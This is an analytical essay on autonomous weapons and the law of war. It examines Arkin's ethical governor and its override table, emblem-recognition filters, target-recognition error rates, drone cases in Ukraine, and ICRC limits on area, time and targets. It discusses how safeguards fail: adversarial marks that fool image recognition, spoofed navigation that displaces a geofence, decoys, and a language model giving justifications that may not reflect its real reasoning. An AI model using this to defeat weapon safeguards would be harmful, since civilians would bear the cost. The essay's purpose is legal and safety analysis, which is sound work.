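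They also made up the figures for the weapons, but the figures illustrate why the order of the search matters. Against a small convoy, a chain gun had a 2% chance of success and endangered civilians within one foot. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet. For a 500-pound guided bomb, the figures were 90% and 2,000 feet. As written, the search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes. If the bomb would probably kill one civilian and the table allowed that, the governor would choose the bomb without checking whether the missile would kill nobody. It finds the least harmful way to use the most effective acceptable weapon, even though a weaker weapon on the same aircraft might do less harm.

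### A tank beside a mosque

Suppose the munition in the invented example carries a governor and finds one of the four tanks parked 60 metres from a mosque. One of the prototype's prohibitions covers cultural property, including religious buildings. Its formula is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The software has identified the tank with enough certainty, so the first statement is true. If a programmer has defined "proximity" as 100 metres, the second is true too. The prohibition is then true, so the governor cancels the attack before it considers the order to destroy tanks. It also reports the reason so a commander or the planning software can look for another option. If the tank drives 50 metres further away, the prohibition becomes false and the munition may attack, provided the other conditions hold.

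This formula differs from the legal rule behind it. The law restricts attacks on protected buildings but sets no 100-metre safe zone around them, and it treats incidental damage to a mosque mainly as a matter of proportionality and precautions. A building can also lose its protection if the enemy fights from it. The code would therefore spare some tanks that an army could lawfully attack, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

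A more dangerous mistake occurs if the mosque is missing from the database. The system then never produces the second statement, so the prohibition evaluates to false and the governor treats the tank as if it stood in an empty field. Evaluations of such a filter should test what it does when a fact is missing. A designer could instead require positive evidence that no protected building is nearby, but the governor would then block many attacks in badly mapped places.

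### What the simulations tested

The prototype ran in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In one scenario, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The designers had set the control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so it ordered a strike. The governor cancelled the order under the cultural-property rule. The scenario was based on a 2006 decision by the US military not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

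In another scenario, a convoy stood close to a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would damage either building and found one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both. The strike might still have killed the people in the taxi, but the table allowed a low level of collateral damage for that target.

Both runs show that the logic works when its inputs are right, but not that a real drone could supply those inputs. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that the technology of the time could not identify targets accurately in most situations, though they believed that machines could eventually do it better than people.

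Arkin later told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that he had not intended the system for use in the field. His team had tried to encode only the parts of the law of war that a robot would need for a narrow task such as clearing a building. He also wanted to restrict such robots to high-intensity combat or wars between states and to keep them out of modern counter-insurgency, the kind of war from which his team drew its Taliban funeral test case.

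### Overrides and a count of mistakes

Arkin and colleagues also built part of a "responsibility advisor", a program that operators must work through before a mission. It checks that they have authority and training, shows them each obligation with related cases from the news, and lists any prohibitions that have changed since their training. They then type their name to accept responsibility. When an experimenter tested the program by posing as a new user, it displayed the right warnings. The team was still studying whether commanders who click through these screens make better decisions.

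The design lets people overrule the governor. An "exclusive or" combines the governor's answer with an override switch, so the weapon can fire when exactly one of the two is "yes":

| Governor permits fire | Override on | Weapon can fire |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

One operator can stop an attack immediately, but allowing an attack that the governor has blocked takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system first shows them which prohibitions they may be violating, and afterwards notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggested that it might be wise to leave out the power to allow blocked attacks, so that the system could err only on the side of not firing.

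The table gives a further reason to do so. Suppose an operator turns the override on to stop an attack that the governor has permitted, as in the last row. The target then moves beside a hospital, and the governor's answer changes to "no". If the override is still on, the second row now applies and the weapon can fire. The two-person procedure should prevent this, but only if the software applies it again whenever the governor's answer changes. A separate stop switch that can only block fire would avoid the problem.

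Two-key controls also protect mainly against one reckless or disloyal individual. A government that wants to remove a prohibition can give both keys to people who will agree.

To deal with mistakes in the field, the team added a number called "guilt". After each strike, the software compares the actual collateral damage with its estimate from before the strike. If the damage is sufficiently worse than predicted, the software multiplies each type of harm by a weight, adds up the results and scales the total by the mission's importance. The full formula also has a threshold for each robot and an adjustment from the operator, which the published calculation leaves out.

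In that calculation, Arkin and colleagues have a robot helicopter drop a bomb that kills two civilians and badly damages a building, although its software predicted neither. Each death has a weight of 1. The error about deaths has a weight of 50, and the error about building damage has a weight of 25. The mission is of medium importance, with a scaling factor of 0.75:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

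This is enough to disable the helicopter's bombs for the rest of the mission, so it uses missiles against the next target. It again kills more civilians than predicted, which raises the total to the maximum of 100 and switches off all its weapons until a person reviews the mission or overrides the restriction. The total cannot fall by itself during a mission.

A robot that becomes less dangerous after each surprise is better than one that does not change its behaviour. The designers acknowledged that they had chosen the weights arbitrarily, but better weights would not fix every problem. A strike that kills exactly as many civilians as the software predicted adds nothing to the score unless a person criticises it, so the score mostly measures surprise. If the mission is highly important, the scaling factor drops to 0.5 and the same two deaths add only 38.5 points. The function would be no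 use inside a loitering munition, which strikes only once, though an army could restrict its other munitions after one makes a mistake.

### Whether anyone can calculate proportionality

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) splits proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all. If a different bomb would kill 50 children in a school instead of 200, someone still has to decide whether the military advantage justifies killing 50. Sharkey considers this a qualitative and subjective decision, which an accountable commander must make from experience and knowledge of the situation.

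The governor's search addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, the software looks up an answer in a table that people filled in earlier. Arkin told Weng that a human assigns the military necessity of each target, and a human must also decide how many deaths count as "low".

That may be defensible for the munition in the invented example, because the value of destroying a tank will probably not change much in 30 minutes. It is harder to defend for a weapon that searches for days while the front moves or the enemy starts to withdraw. Even when the flight is short, the commander scores "tanks" in general, while proportionality concerns a particular attack. A tank that is shelling a town and one that has broken down on a farm match the same target profile, but destroying them brings very different advantages.

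Lawyers who accept Sharkey's premise can still disagree about its consequences. Sebastian Wuschka argued that using autonomous weapons would necessarily violate the proportionality requirement. Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) agrees that armies cannot at present delegate the proportionality assessment to a machine, but disputes his conclusion. That conclusion would not follow if a commander could make the assessment before launch and keep the weapon within the assumptions behind it.

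Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, raises an objection that better software could not overcome. He argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity all implicitly require human judgment, so people have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate. He also argues that an automated process cannot give a human life the consideration that morality requires. He finds this duty implicit in existing law and wants a treaty to make it explicit. Someone who thinks the law concerns only an attack's outcome will reject his premise, and testing a weapon could not settle that disagreement.

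In his UNODA chapter, Arkin asks whether robots could follow the law of war as well as human soldiers do, or better. He thinks they may one day, partly because they could combine information from more sensors and sources than a person could handle in the time available. If he is right, a robot that sometimes kills civilians unlawfully could still save lives by doing so less often than the soldiers it replaces. This is a serious argument, and banning such a robot would mean more unlawful civilian deaths. But the governor's simulations did not compare robots with soldiers, so they offer no evidence that robots would do better.

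In a survey by Arkin's own project, 66% of participants favoured holding robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical participant was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a lot of computer experience, so the figure is a poor guide to wider opinion.

Sharkey and Arkin disagree partly about what the governor is. Sharkey is wrong that it has no inference engine, since the prototype evaluated its constraints with a logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp. He is right that it depends entirely on other systems to distinguish a wounded soldier from a baby. He also objects to calling robots "ethical" or "humane", because the words encourage people to credit machines with moral reasoning. He compares the robot to a thermostat that the law forces an unscrupulous care home owner to install. It keeps the residents warm, but nobody would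 call it ethical. Arkin and colleagues themselves warned that "guilt" was only the name of a variable, and a buyer would lose nothing by reading it as "unexpected damage".

The law's wording is hard to translate into software, even before the question of proportionality arises. Arkin acknowledges in his UNODA chapter that ethical codes are abstract, that their terms change meaning with context and that their rules often conflict. Sharkey gives the example of Additional Protocol I, which defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. That definition gives software no positive features to look for. In a 2011 speech quoted by Asaro, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, called building a weapon capable of applying the law a "monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible".

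### Blocking only what is clearly protected

Much of this difficulty disappears if the software does not have to work out which attacks are lawful. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a filter that recognises a short list of things nobody may attack, including protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. People choose the target as usual, and the weapon aborts if it unexpectedly detects something on the list. They call this "MinAI", for minimally-just autonomy using artificial intelligence, and contrast it with Arkin's governor, which they think is too ambitious a design because it must reason about everything that is permissible.

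The filter could go into ordinary guided weapons as well as autonomous ones. Galliott and Scholz mention a missile that hits a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hits a bridge as a passenger train crosses it. A missile that recognised the emblem in its last seconds might turn away. A false alarm would waste a missile, while a missed emblem would leave people no worse off than without the filter. The main risk is that commanders might order doubtful strikes more often because they trusted the filter to catch their mistakes.

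But the filter protects very few people. If two of the 196 other vehicles in the invented example are marked ambulances, the filter may save those two but does nothing for the other 194, because ordinary vehicles such as family cars carry no emblem.

It also would not stop a deliberate attack on a hospital, because the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the planners did not expect. If they know about the hospital and order the strike anyway, the weapon carries it out. Galliott and Scholz chose this design partly because an enemy might paint a red cross on a tank to escape attack, which is perfidy, a form of deception that the law of war forbids. Under this design, planners who discovered the trick could still attack the tank.

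Someone could also alter an emblem so that people recognise it but software does not. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear and tear to stop signs, and image-recognition software classified every one as a 45-mile-per-hour speed sign. Other researchers then tried software that first locates the sign within a whole image, and it recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that would work at every distance, at every angle and in all lighting, but they call for more research. Tests on stop signs are weak evidence of how well a diving missile would recognise a muddy red cross, and Galliott and Scholz report no tests of their own filter.

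Changing the protective emblem might help more than improving the software. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) proposes one that works across several frequencies, and considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Authentication could expose a fake red cross on a tank. But if armies came to rely on such signals, a clinic with a broken transmitter might be in more danger than it is now.

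### What a proof about the software covers

Programmers can sometimes prove that a filter follows its rules. Ordinary testing tries a program on selected cases, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case in a model of the program. One method, model checking, examines every state that the model can reach. Suppose a simple filter has ten yes-or-no inputs, one of which is "red cross detected". The inputs have 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations, and the answer to "red cross detected" is yes in 512 of them. A model checker can establish that none of those 512 leads to "fire". It could also find the fault in the override table if given the rule that a weapon must never fire while a stop order is in force.

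Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues in Britain have applied formal verification to software that makes ethical choices. Arkin's UNODA chapter describes their work on uncrewed civil aircraft. Their software represents its information, goals and plans explicitly and checks the plans against the rules of good airmanship. It might have to choose what to do when fuel is low or another aircraft is behaving erratically. Verification is meant to ensure that it selects the most ethical plan available under the rules people have given it.

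The proof does not establish that those rules are right or that the fuel gauge is accurate. Similarly, a proof that "red cross detected" always blocks an attack would be valid even for a weapon whose camera never detected a red cross. It would cover what happens after release only if the model included the weapon's flight and its ability to turn away. Someone would also have to check that the code installed in the weapon matches the model.

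Proofs are most useful when a rule depends on simple measurements. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School gave underwater robots constraints that kept them out of certain areas, and tested whether the robots could still complete a search. The boundary and the robot's position are both coordinates, so people are unlikely to disagree about what the rule means, although a navigation error could still take the robot across the boundary.

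Instead of writing formulas, a developer could give a language model the rules of engagement and a description of the scene. The model could then apply words such as "civilian" and "excessive" without anyone defining them in code. But the developer could no longer check every case, because people can describe the same scene in countless ways, and a change of wording may change the model's answer.

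Arkin and colleagues kept this kind of opaque machine learning out of the ethical parts of their design and wanted operators to be able to inspect any change to the constraints. A language model can write a legal justification for its answer, but the justification may not reflect how it reached that answer. A cautious designer could let the model veto attacks that a verified filter had allowed, but not approve any that the filter had blocked. The model's mistakes could then prevent a lawful attack, but could not permit an attack on a marked ambulance that the filter had blocked.

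## Whether the machine can recognise what the rule protects

Arkin's governor and the emblem filter both depend on recognition software for statements such as "this is a tank" or "this is an ambulance". If the software labels a school bus as a tank, a rule against attacking civilians is not triggered, because nothing in the weapon's data marks the bus as civilian.

### From sensor data to a target

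Some target profiles are simple. A weapon that attacks radars can compare a signal's frequency with those on a list. But a tank's appearance in a photograph changes with angle, distance, light and mud, so developers train recognition software on many labelled images. The resulting profile may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read as a description of a tank.

In flight, the software marks part of the image and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for each class the developers supplied. People set a threshold, as they do for Arkin's governor. If the threshold is 0.9, a vehicle that scores 0.91 becomes a target and one that scores 0.89 does not. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said that the software in today's drones compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation the way an operator does.

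A score of 0.95 for "tank" means a 95% chance that the vehicle is a tank only if the software is "calibrated". To check this, someone would have to collect, say, 1,000 vehicles that scored about 0.95 and see whether about 950 were tanks. Recognition software often scores too high, especially on objects unlike its training images. In one common design, the scores for all classes must add up to 1, so if the developers supplied only "tank", "car" and "lorry", the software has to divide a total score of 1 among those three even when the object is a combine harvester.

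Calibration can also fail when the software moves to a new place. Suppose its developers calibrated it on equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles. Among vehicles that scored 0.95, tanks outnumbered the rest by 19 to 1. In the invented example, there are 49 other vehicles for every tank. The odds that a vehicle with the same score is a tank are therefore 19 to 49, or a 28% chance, even if every car and lorry looks just like those in the developers' images.

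### Why half the flags are wrong

The munition's error rates sound good. It flags 95% of tanks and only 2% of other vehicles. If it examines all 200 vehicles, the average results are:

tanks flagged = 4 × 0.95 = 3.8

other vehicles flagged = 196 × 0.02 = 3.9

About half the flags are wrong, because 2% of the many other vehicles is about as many as 95% of the few tanks. If an army launched 100 of these munitions over 100 such areas, and each dived at the first vehicle it flagged, roughly 50 would hit something other than a tank. If 40 of the 200 vehicles were tanks, about 92% of the same software's flags would be correct. A manufacturer therefore can't state how often a weapon will choose the right target without knowing what else is in the area, and sending the weapon somewhere with fewer other vehicles helps as much as better software.

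Raising the threshold removes many of the wrong flags but also some of the right ones. The stricter settings in this table use invented error rates, and the last column assumes that the software's chance of missing one tank doesn't depend on whether it missed another:

| Setting | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are tanks | Chance of flagging no tank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
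| Original (95% and 2%) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 49% | almost 0 |
| Strict (70% and 0.2%) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 88% | 0.8% |
| Very strict (40% and 0.02%) | 1.6 | 0.04 | 98% | 13% |

The strict setting seems to have little drawback for a munition that can strike only once. It misses more tanks, but the munition needs to find only one. The drawback is greater if the munition has time to examine only a few vehicles, or if the tanks all stand under the same netting in the same fog. The software may then miss all of them, and a commander who keeps losing munitions this way will want to lower the threshold.

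A second sensor can help more than a higher threshold. If a heat sensor with the same error rates also had to flag the vehicle, and its errors were independent of the camera's, the munition would flag 3.6 tanks and only 0.08 other vehicles. But the errors would probably be related, since a large tracked excavator with a hot engine may look like a tank to both sensors. Repeated looks at the same excavator would not help either.

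### What tests have measured

Published results for military recognition software range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending largely on how closely the test resembles the training. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested widely used programs on footage that none of the programs' developers could have seen. The team, which included the Dutch research institute TNO and arms companies such as Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, used 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded in France and Norway. The frames showed people, cars, vans and armoured vehicles such as T-72 tanks, sometimes in snow or rain or partly behind trees.

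The best program reached an average precision of 29.3%, where a perfect program would score 100%. Average precision combines the share of real objects a program finds with the share of its finds that are real, across all confidence thresholds, so the score does not mean that the program found 29.3% of the objects. A find counted as correct only if the program's box overlapped a hand-drawn box closely enough.

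Objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels were the hardest to recognise in aerial images, and no program reached 10% on them under a stricter version of the measure. A seven-metre tank spans 32 pixels only if each pixel covers about 22 centimetres of ground, so targets become harder to recognise when a munition climbs to search a wider area, unless it has a better camera.

These results understate what a purpose-built weapon could do. The programs were trained on civilian images, and some lost marks because the boxes they drew around tanks left out the gun barrel, which matters little for aiming at the tank. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one program's score on the aerial videos from 17.5% to 27.1%, but lowered its score on the ground-level videos from 26.9% to 18.9%. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that developers still need to train on military images. On the other hand, the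 test was easier than what the law requires, because it put tanks and family cars in a single class, "vehicle". A program could have scored 100% without being able to tell them apart.

*YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6% accuracy for software that its own developers built and tested on thermal images of vehicles as far as 5 kilometres away, a task it describes as prohibitive for human vision. The software also improved on an older program in "decorrelated" testing, where the test distances differ from those in training, but the paper still calls this a difficult problem. The 99.6% is an upper figure from images related to the training set, and accuracy is a different measure from average precision, so the two results can't be ranked against each other. Even if the software made mistakes on only 0.4% of tanks and 0.4% of other vehicles in the invented example, it would flag about four tanks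 and 0.8 other vehicles, so about one flag in six would be wrong.

### Final guidance in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian drones avoid most of this problem because a person picks the target and the software only has to track it. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software then follows it and steers the drone, even if jamming cuts the link. Steep dives sometimes break the satellite connection too, according to a Ukrainian drone regiment's analyst quoted in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target chosen in advance.

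In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced what it called the first large-scale trial of AI-guided drones using a single scenario. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

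Three attempts are too few to measure reliability. A drone that hits only half the time would pass this test half the time. The announcement also doesn't mention any civilian vehicles that the drones had to distinguish from the armoured one. The trial is decent evidence that these drones can reach a moving target without a pilot, but it provides no error rate for distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

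A Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is closer to the case that worries the ICRC. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to clear a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians.

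The evidence that the drone chose its own target is stronger than the evidence about the V2U or the Kargu-2. The recovered computer modules were unencrypted, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators could read the terrain images and the code listing which classes of object the drone should attack. Ukrainian officers also detected no radio traffic from the group of drones. Nvidia confirmed only that photographs showed its hardware, which students and robot builders also use.

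Nobody has shown that the software mistook one thing for another. The drone hit a wall on the way to its target. Even if it had recognised a propane tank perfectly, it would still have attacked a normally civilian object in a place where people buy fuel. Someone had put the wrong kind of object in the target profile, so more accurate recognition would have made the weapon better at finding such objects.

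### Failures that a high average can hide

A program's average test score depends on the mix of test images. Suppose a program labels 990 clear images correctly and all ten foggy ones incorrectly. It scores 99% but is useless in fog. Adding more clear images to the test would raise the score without making the weapon safer.

Radar works in fog and darkness, but identifying objects in radar images has its own difficulties. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reviews software that identifies objects in images built from the echoes received by a moving radar. According to the review, such software should keep working when a target changes its pose or shape or is partly hidden, when the image is noisy, and when an enemy jams the signal. It should also cope with targets, conditions and sensors missing from its training data. A weapon will meet many of these difficulties at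 once, and an enemy will try to add to them.

An enemy can use decoys to attract a weapon and camouflage to hide from it. A decoy tank wastes the attacker's munition, and if it stands in a village, the explosion happens near people's homes. Camouflage endangers civilians less directly. If tanks start to look like lorries, the attacker may widen the profile or lower the threshold to catch them, and ordinary lorries will then match too. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites hacking, deception and other countermeasures as reasons to expect autonomous weapons to be less reliable in war than in peacetime.

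More training images can reduce these failures, though the enemy will keep changing what the weapon sees. Extra images can't help when two objects look identical and the law protects only one.

### Military by nature or by use

Under the law, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by nature. The ICRC's example of an objective by use is a hotel that temporarily houses troops. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross could qualify by purpose.

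The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. If a munition took off at 10:00 with that bus as its target profile, the soldiers could get off at 10:15 and schoolchildren could board at 10:20. The bus's shape, colour and engine heat would not have changed, so a perfect match with the profile would lead to an attack on children. To avoid this, the weapon would need to detect who is on board and predict what the driver is about to do.

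The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These remain military targets for longer and usually look less like civilian objects. A weapon that searches for a particular type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers may attack similar trucks full of refugees.

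Under this limit, an operator could still mark an individual lorry as a target, but a drone could not search for lorries by itself. Armies would lose a valuable capability, because supplies often travel in ordinary lorries. An expert quoted by UNN believes Ukraine uses AI target recognition in its long-range strikes on Russian logistics.

The limit also does not prevent recognition errors. The munition in the invented example already has a profile that is military by nature, "tank", and still flags 3.9 other vehicles. Separately, the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle when they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. A commander who knew the munition's error rates could hardly avoid expecting that. It is less obvious whether an attack with the very strict setting, which flags 0.04 other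 vehicles on average, would be indiscriminate, because the ICRC's wording sets no acceptable number.

### Weapons that target people

People change legal status faster than vehicles do, and with fewer visible signs. Combatants are lawful targets because of their status, even when they are not fighting, until they surrender or become helpless through wounds or sickness. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, whose protection depends on his intent. If he plans to keep the weapons for himself, he remains protected, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he is a lawful target while he does it.

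Soldiers have no agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States treat a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle may move almost the same way as one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. An "enemy soldier" profile that relies on uniform and weapon could match all of these soldiers.

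A swarm of autonomous weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury may go on attacking until nobody is left alive. The ICRC warns that this could violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

For these reasons the ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people, including any whose target profile represents a person. The ban would not cover a weapon aimed at a tank, even if a crew is inside. The ICRC compares the ban to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which also harm people without anyone choosing the victim. In its August working paper, the ICRC adds that police forces, criminals and terrorists might acquire such weapons. The draft text that states were considering that month included neither this ban nor the limit to objects that are military by nature.

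The ICRC says its ban reflects present practice, in which autonomous weapons attack objects. That description may already be out of date. According to Tom's Hardware, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He may have meant that operators chose the soldiers and software only guided the drones to them.

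An opponent of the ban can point out that an artillery shell doesn't recognise surrender either, and the law still allows artillery. The ICRC would reply that a gunner chooses what to fire at, when and where. This difference matters most when a weapon searches for a long time. A shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, but someone who launches a munition that searches for half an hour has to answer for everyone who might match its target profile during that time. The opponent's objection is stronger when the weapon searches one trench for 30 seconds.

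### Whether machines would do better than soldiers

If Arkin is right that machines without fear or anger could make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban on weapons that target people could lead to more civilian deaths. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which relays the New York Times investigation, says that self-targeting drones can hunt objects more precisely than a human pilot. It gives no measurements and also reports critics' fear that such drones may be worse at distinguishing civilians from combatants.

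Some of the advantage is plausible. Software can process thermal images of things too far away for the naked eye to see, and it doesn't tire over long shifts. A drone that steers itself accurately may also miss less often, which reduces harm to people near the target. But hitting a target accurately is a different skill from choosing the right one, and the results from Ukraine and *YOLOatr* provide no evidence that machines are better at recognising who is protected.

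Remote control also weakens the argument from fear, because someone flying a drone from a safe distance doesn't have to fear being shot by the people on the screen, and a person still chooses the target. A fair comparison would therefore be between the machine and a remote operator with the same video. If jamming makes remote control impossible, the alternative may be artillery, an infantry assault or no attack.

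Researchers could make part of this comparison without killing anyone by showing operators and software the same recordings of soldiers, farmers, medics, people surrendering and wounded people, allowing both the same time, and counting the wrongful attacks and missed targets. The recordings would have to come from places and units that the developers had not used for training. Liezenga and colleagues compared programs only with one another.

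Even if human operators and autonomous weapons had the same average error rate, their mistakes would be spread differently. A hundred operators will make somewhat different mistakes, whereas a hundred munitions with the same software may all mistake the same farm tool for a rifle. The developer can correct that mistake in every copy at once, but only after someone has found it, perhaps from the deaths it caused.

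The best technical case for an anti-personnel weapon uses a much narrower target profile than "enemy soldier", such as a person who is firing a weapon at that moment. A soldier who had dropped his rifle would not match this profile, nor would most farmers or medics. Such a weapon might be safer for civilians than one that recognises uniforms. But it would have to stop an attack within the second or two in which a person can drop a rifle or collapse, and to identify who had fired when several people stood together.

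## Limits on area, time, targets and recall

Even good recognition software will sometimes flag the wrong vehicle. Mission limits reduce the opportunities for this error, and a machine can follow them without any moral or legal understanding. A weapon needs only position data to stay inside an area and a clock to stop after 30 minutes.

In the invented example, the munition searches 100 square kilometres that hold four tanks and 196 other vehicles, and about half of its flags are wrong. Suppose the commander confines the search to a smaller area that holds all four tanks and only 16 other vehicles. With the same software, the average results are:

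tanks flagged = 4 × 0.95 = 3.8

other vehicles flagged = 16 × 0.02 = 0.3

share of flags that are tanks = 3.8 ÷ (3.8 + 0.3) = about 92%

With the smaller area, wrong flags fall from 3.9 to 0.3. The strict threshold in the previous section achieved a similar share, 88%, but it also cut the number of tanks flagged from 3.8 to 2.8. The smaller area doesn't reduce the number of tanks flagged as long as the tanks are in it.

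### What the planner has to know

The calculation mainly assumes that the planner knows roughly where the tanks are. If traffic is equally dense throughout the 100 square kilometres, an area containing 16 vehicles would cover about 8 square kilometres, or a square just under 3 kilometres wide. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour would get from the middle of that square to its edge in about three minutes, so a 20-minute-old sighting may be useless unless the tanks are dug in.

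The calculation also assumes that no other traffic arrives. If a road brings four vehicles into the square every minute, 120 will enter during a 30-minute flight, and the share of correct flags will fall to 58%. If the munition can examine everything in five minutes, only 20 will enter and the share will be 84%. A small area therefore needs a short time limit too.

If the planner is wrong and all the tanks have left, the software will be wrong about every vehicle it flags, but the smaller area still limits the harm. Assuming its mistakes are independent, the software has a 28% chance of flagging at least one of the 16 other vehicles in the smaller area, compared with a 98% chance of flagging at least one of the 196 in the larger area. In the smaller area, the munition would probably run out of time without attacking anything.

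A limited search is most useful when scouts have a recent but approximate location for the tanks, or when a remote operator cannot keep a video link open long enough to find one. If the commander knew exactly where the tanks were, an operator could pick one.

### Boundaries, clocks and counters

Software stores an area limit, often called a geofence, as a list of coordinates. It repeatedly compares the weapon's position with the boundary and turns the weapon back or blocks an attack when necessary. It should check the target's position too, because a munition just inside the boundary could dive at a lorry just outside it.

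A geofence is only as reliable as the weapon's navigation. Satellite navigation signals are weak, and an enemy can jam or imitate them. If false signals make the munition place itself 5 kilometres west of its true position, the area it searches moves 5 kilometres east. The weapon would then search the wrong village, even though the software was enforcing the boundary correctly. A second method, such as comparing the ground below with stored images, can reveal the error, but this helps only if the software forbids attacks when the two methods give different positions.

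An enemy has fewer ways to interfere with a clock inside the weapon, though the clock has to keep counting if the computer restarts. Deciding what should happen when time runs out is harder. If the software only ends the search, an armed aircraft is still in the air. If the software detonates the warhead, the explosion may happen above a house. The weapon could disarm itself and crash in a field that planners chose beforehand, but it would need working navigation to get there, and the explosives would remain on the ground.

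Fuel limits how long and how far a munition can fly, whatever its software does. In still air, a munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for at most 30 minutes cannot hit anything more than 50 kilometres from its launch point.

A limit on target type usually depends on recognition, so it fails whenever the software mistakes a lorry for a tank. The choice of sensor can make the limit more reliable. A weapon that has only a radar receiver cannot home in on a car that transmits nothing, although it might attack a civilian radar. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the experts' final session, China objected to limits on scale, duration and area as too restrictive, and suggested keeping only the limit on types of targets. It argued that different battles call for different measures. Its proposal would have kept the limit that depends most on recognition and dropped those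 on duration and area, which require only a clock and the weapon's position.

A counter can limit the number of attacks. The munition in the example can attack only once, but a drone with eight missiles could fire at nearly eight flagged vehicles in the original area, and about half would not be tanks. If the drone had to stop after two attacks and wait for new permission, it would hit about one wrong vehicle on average before a person could review the results. Norway described such reauthorisation as a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. But the limit has to cover the whole operation, because 100 munitions limited to one attack each can still make 100 attacks.

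All these limits can be set too loosely to constrain a weapon. The December 2025 draft would have confined autonomous weapons to a "defined perimeter", but an army could draw that perimeter around a whole country. The ICRC acknowledged that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or duration. The United States said that the law of war does not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract.

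One maximum area would not suit every battle, because ten square kilometres of open sea may contain no civilians while a single city block may contain hundreds. A rule could instead limit the number of wrong flags a commander may expect. If the maximum were 0.1, software with a 2% error rate could search an area with no more than five vehicles that aren't targets. The army would need accurate error rates and a recent count of the traffic, but two planners with the same figures would reach the same answer.

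### When the weapon can change its own limits

Limits on area and time do not really constrain a weapon that can change them itself. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS banned significant changes without a human, including those made through machine learning in real time. The September 2026 report replaced that draft. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

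A designer can enforce such a ban by storing the parameters in memory that the weapon's other software can read but not alter, and by requiring a commander's cryptographic key for any change. The designer also has to freeze the recognition software. If that software keeps learning in flight, the numbers it uses to recognise a "tank" change, and the weapon may start to attack lorries even though the target stored in memory is still "tank".

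Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records concern about the word "significantly". An extra 500 metres might be insignificant in a desert, but in a town it might take in a school. Belgium also noted that an employee of the weapon's manufacturer could satisfy the rule by approving a major change the weapon proposed. It wanted the approval to come from a human operating the system.

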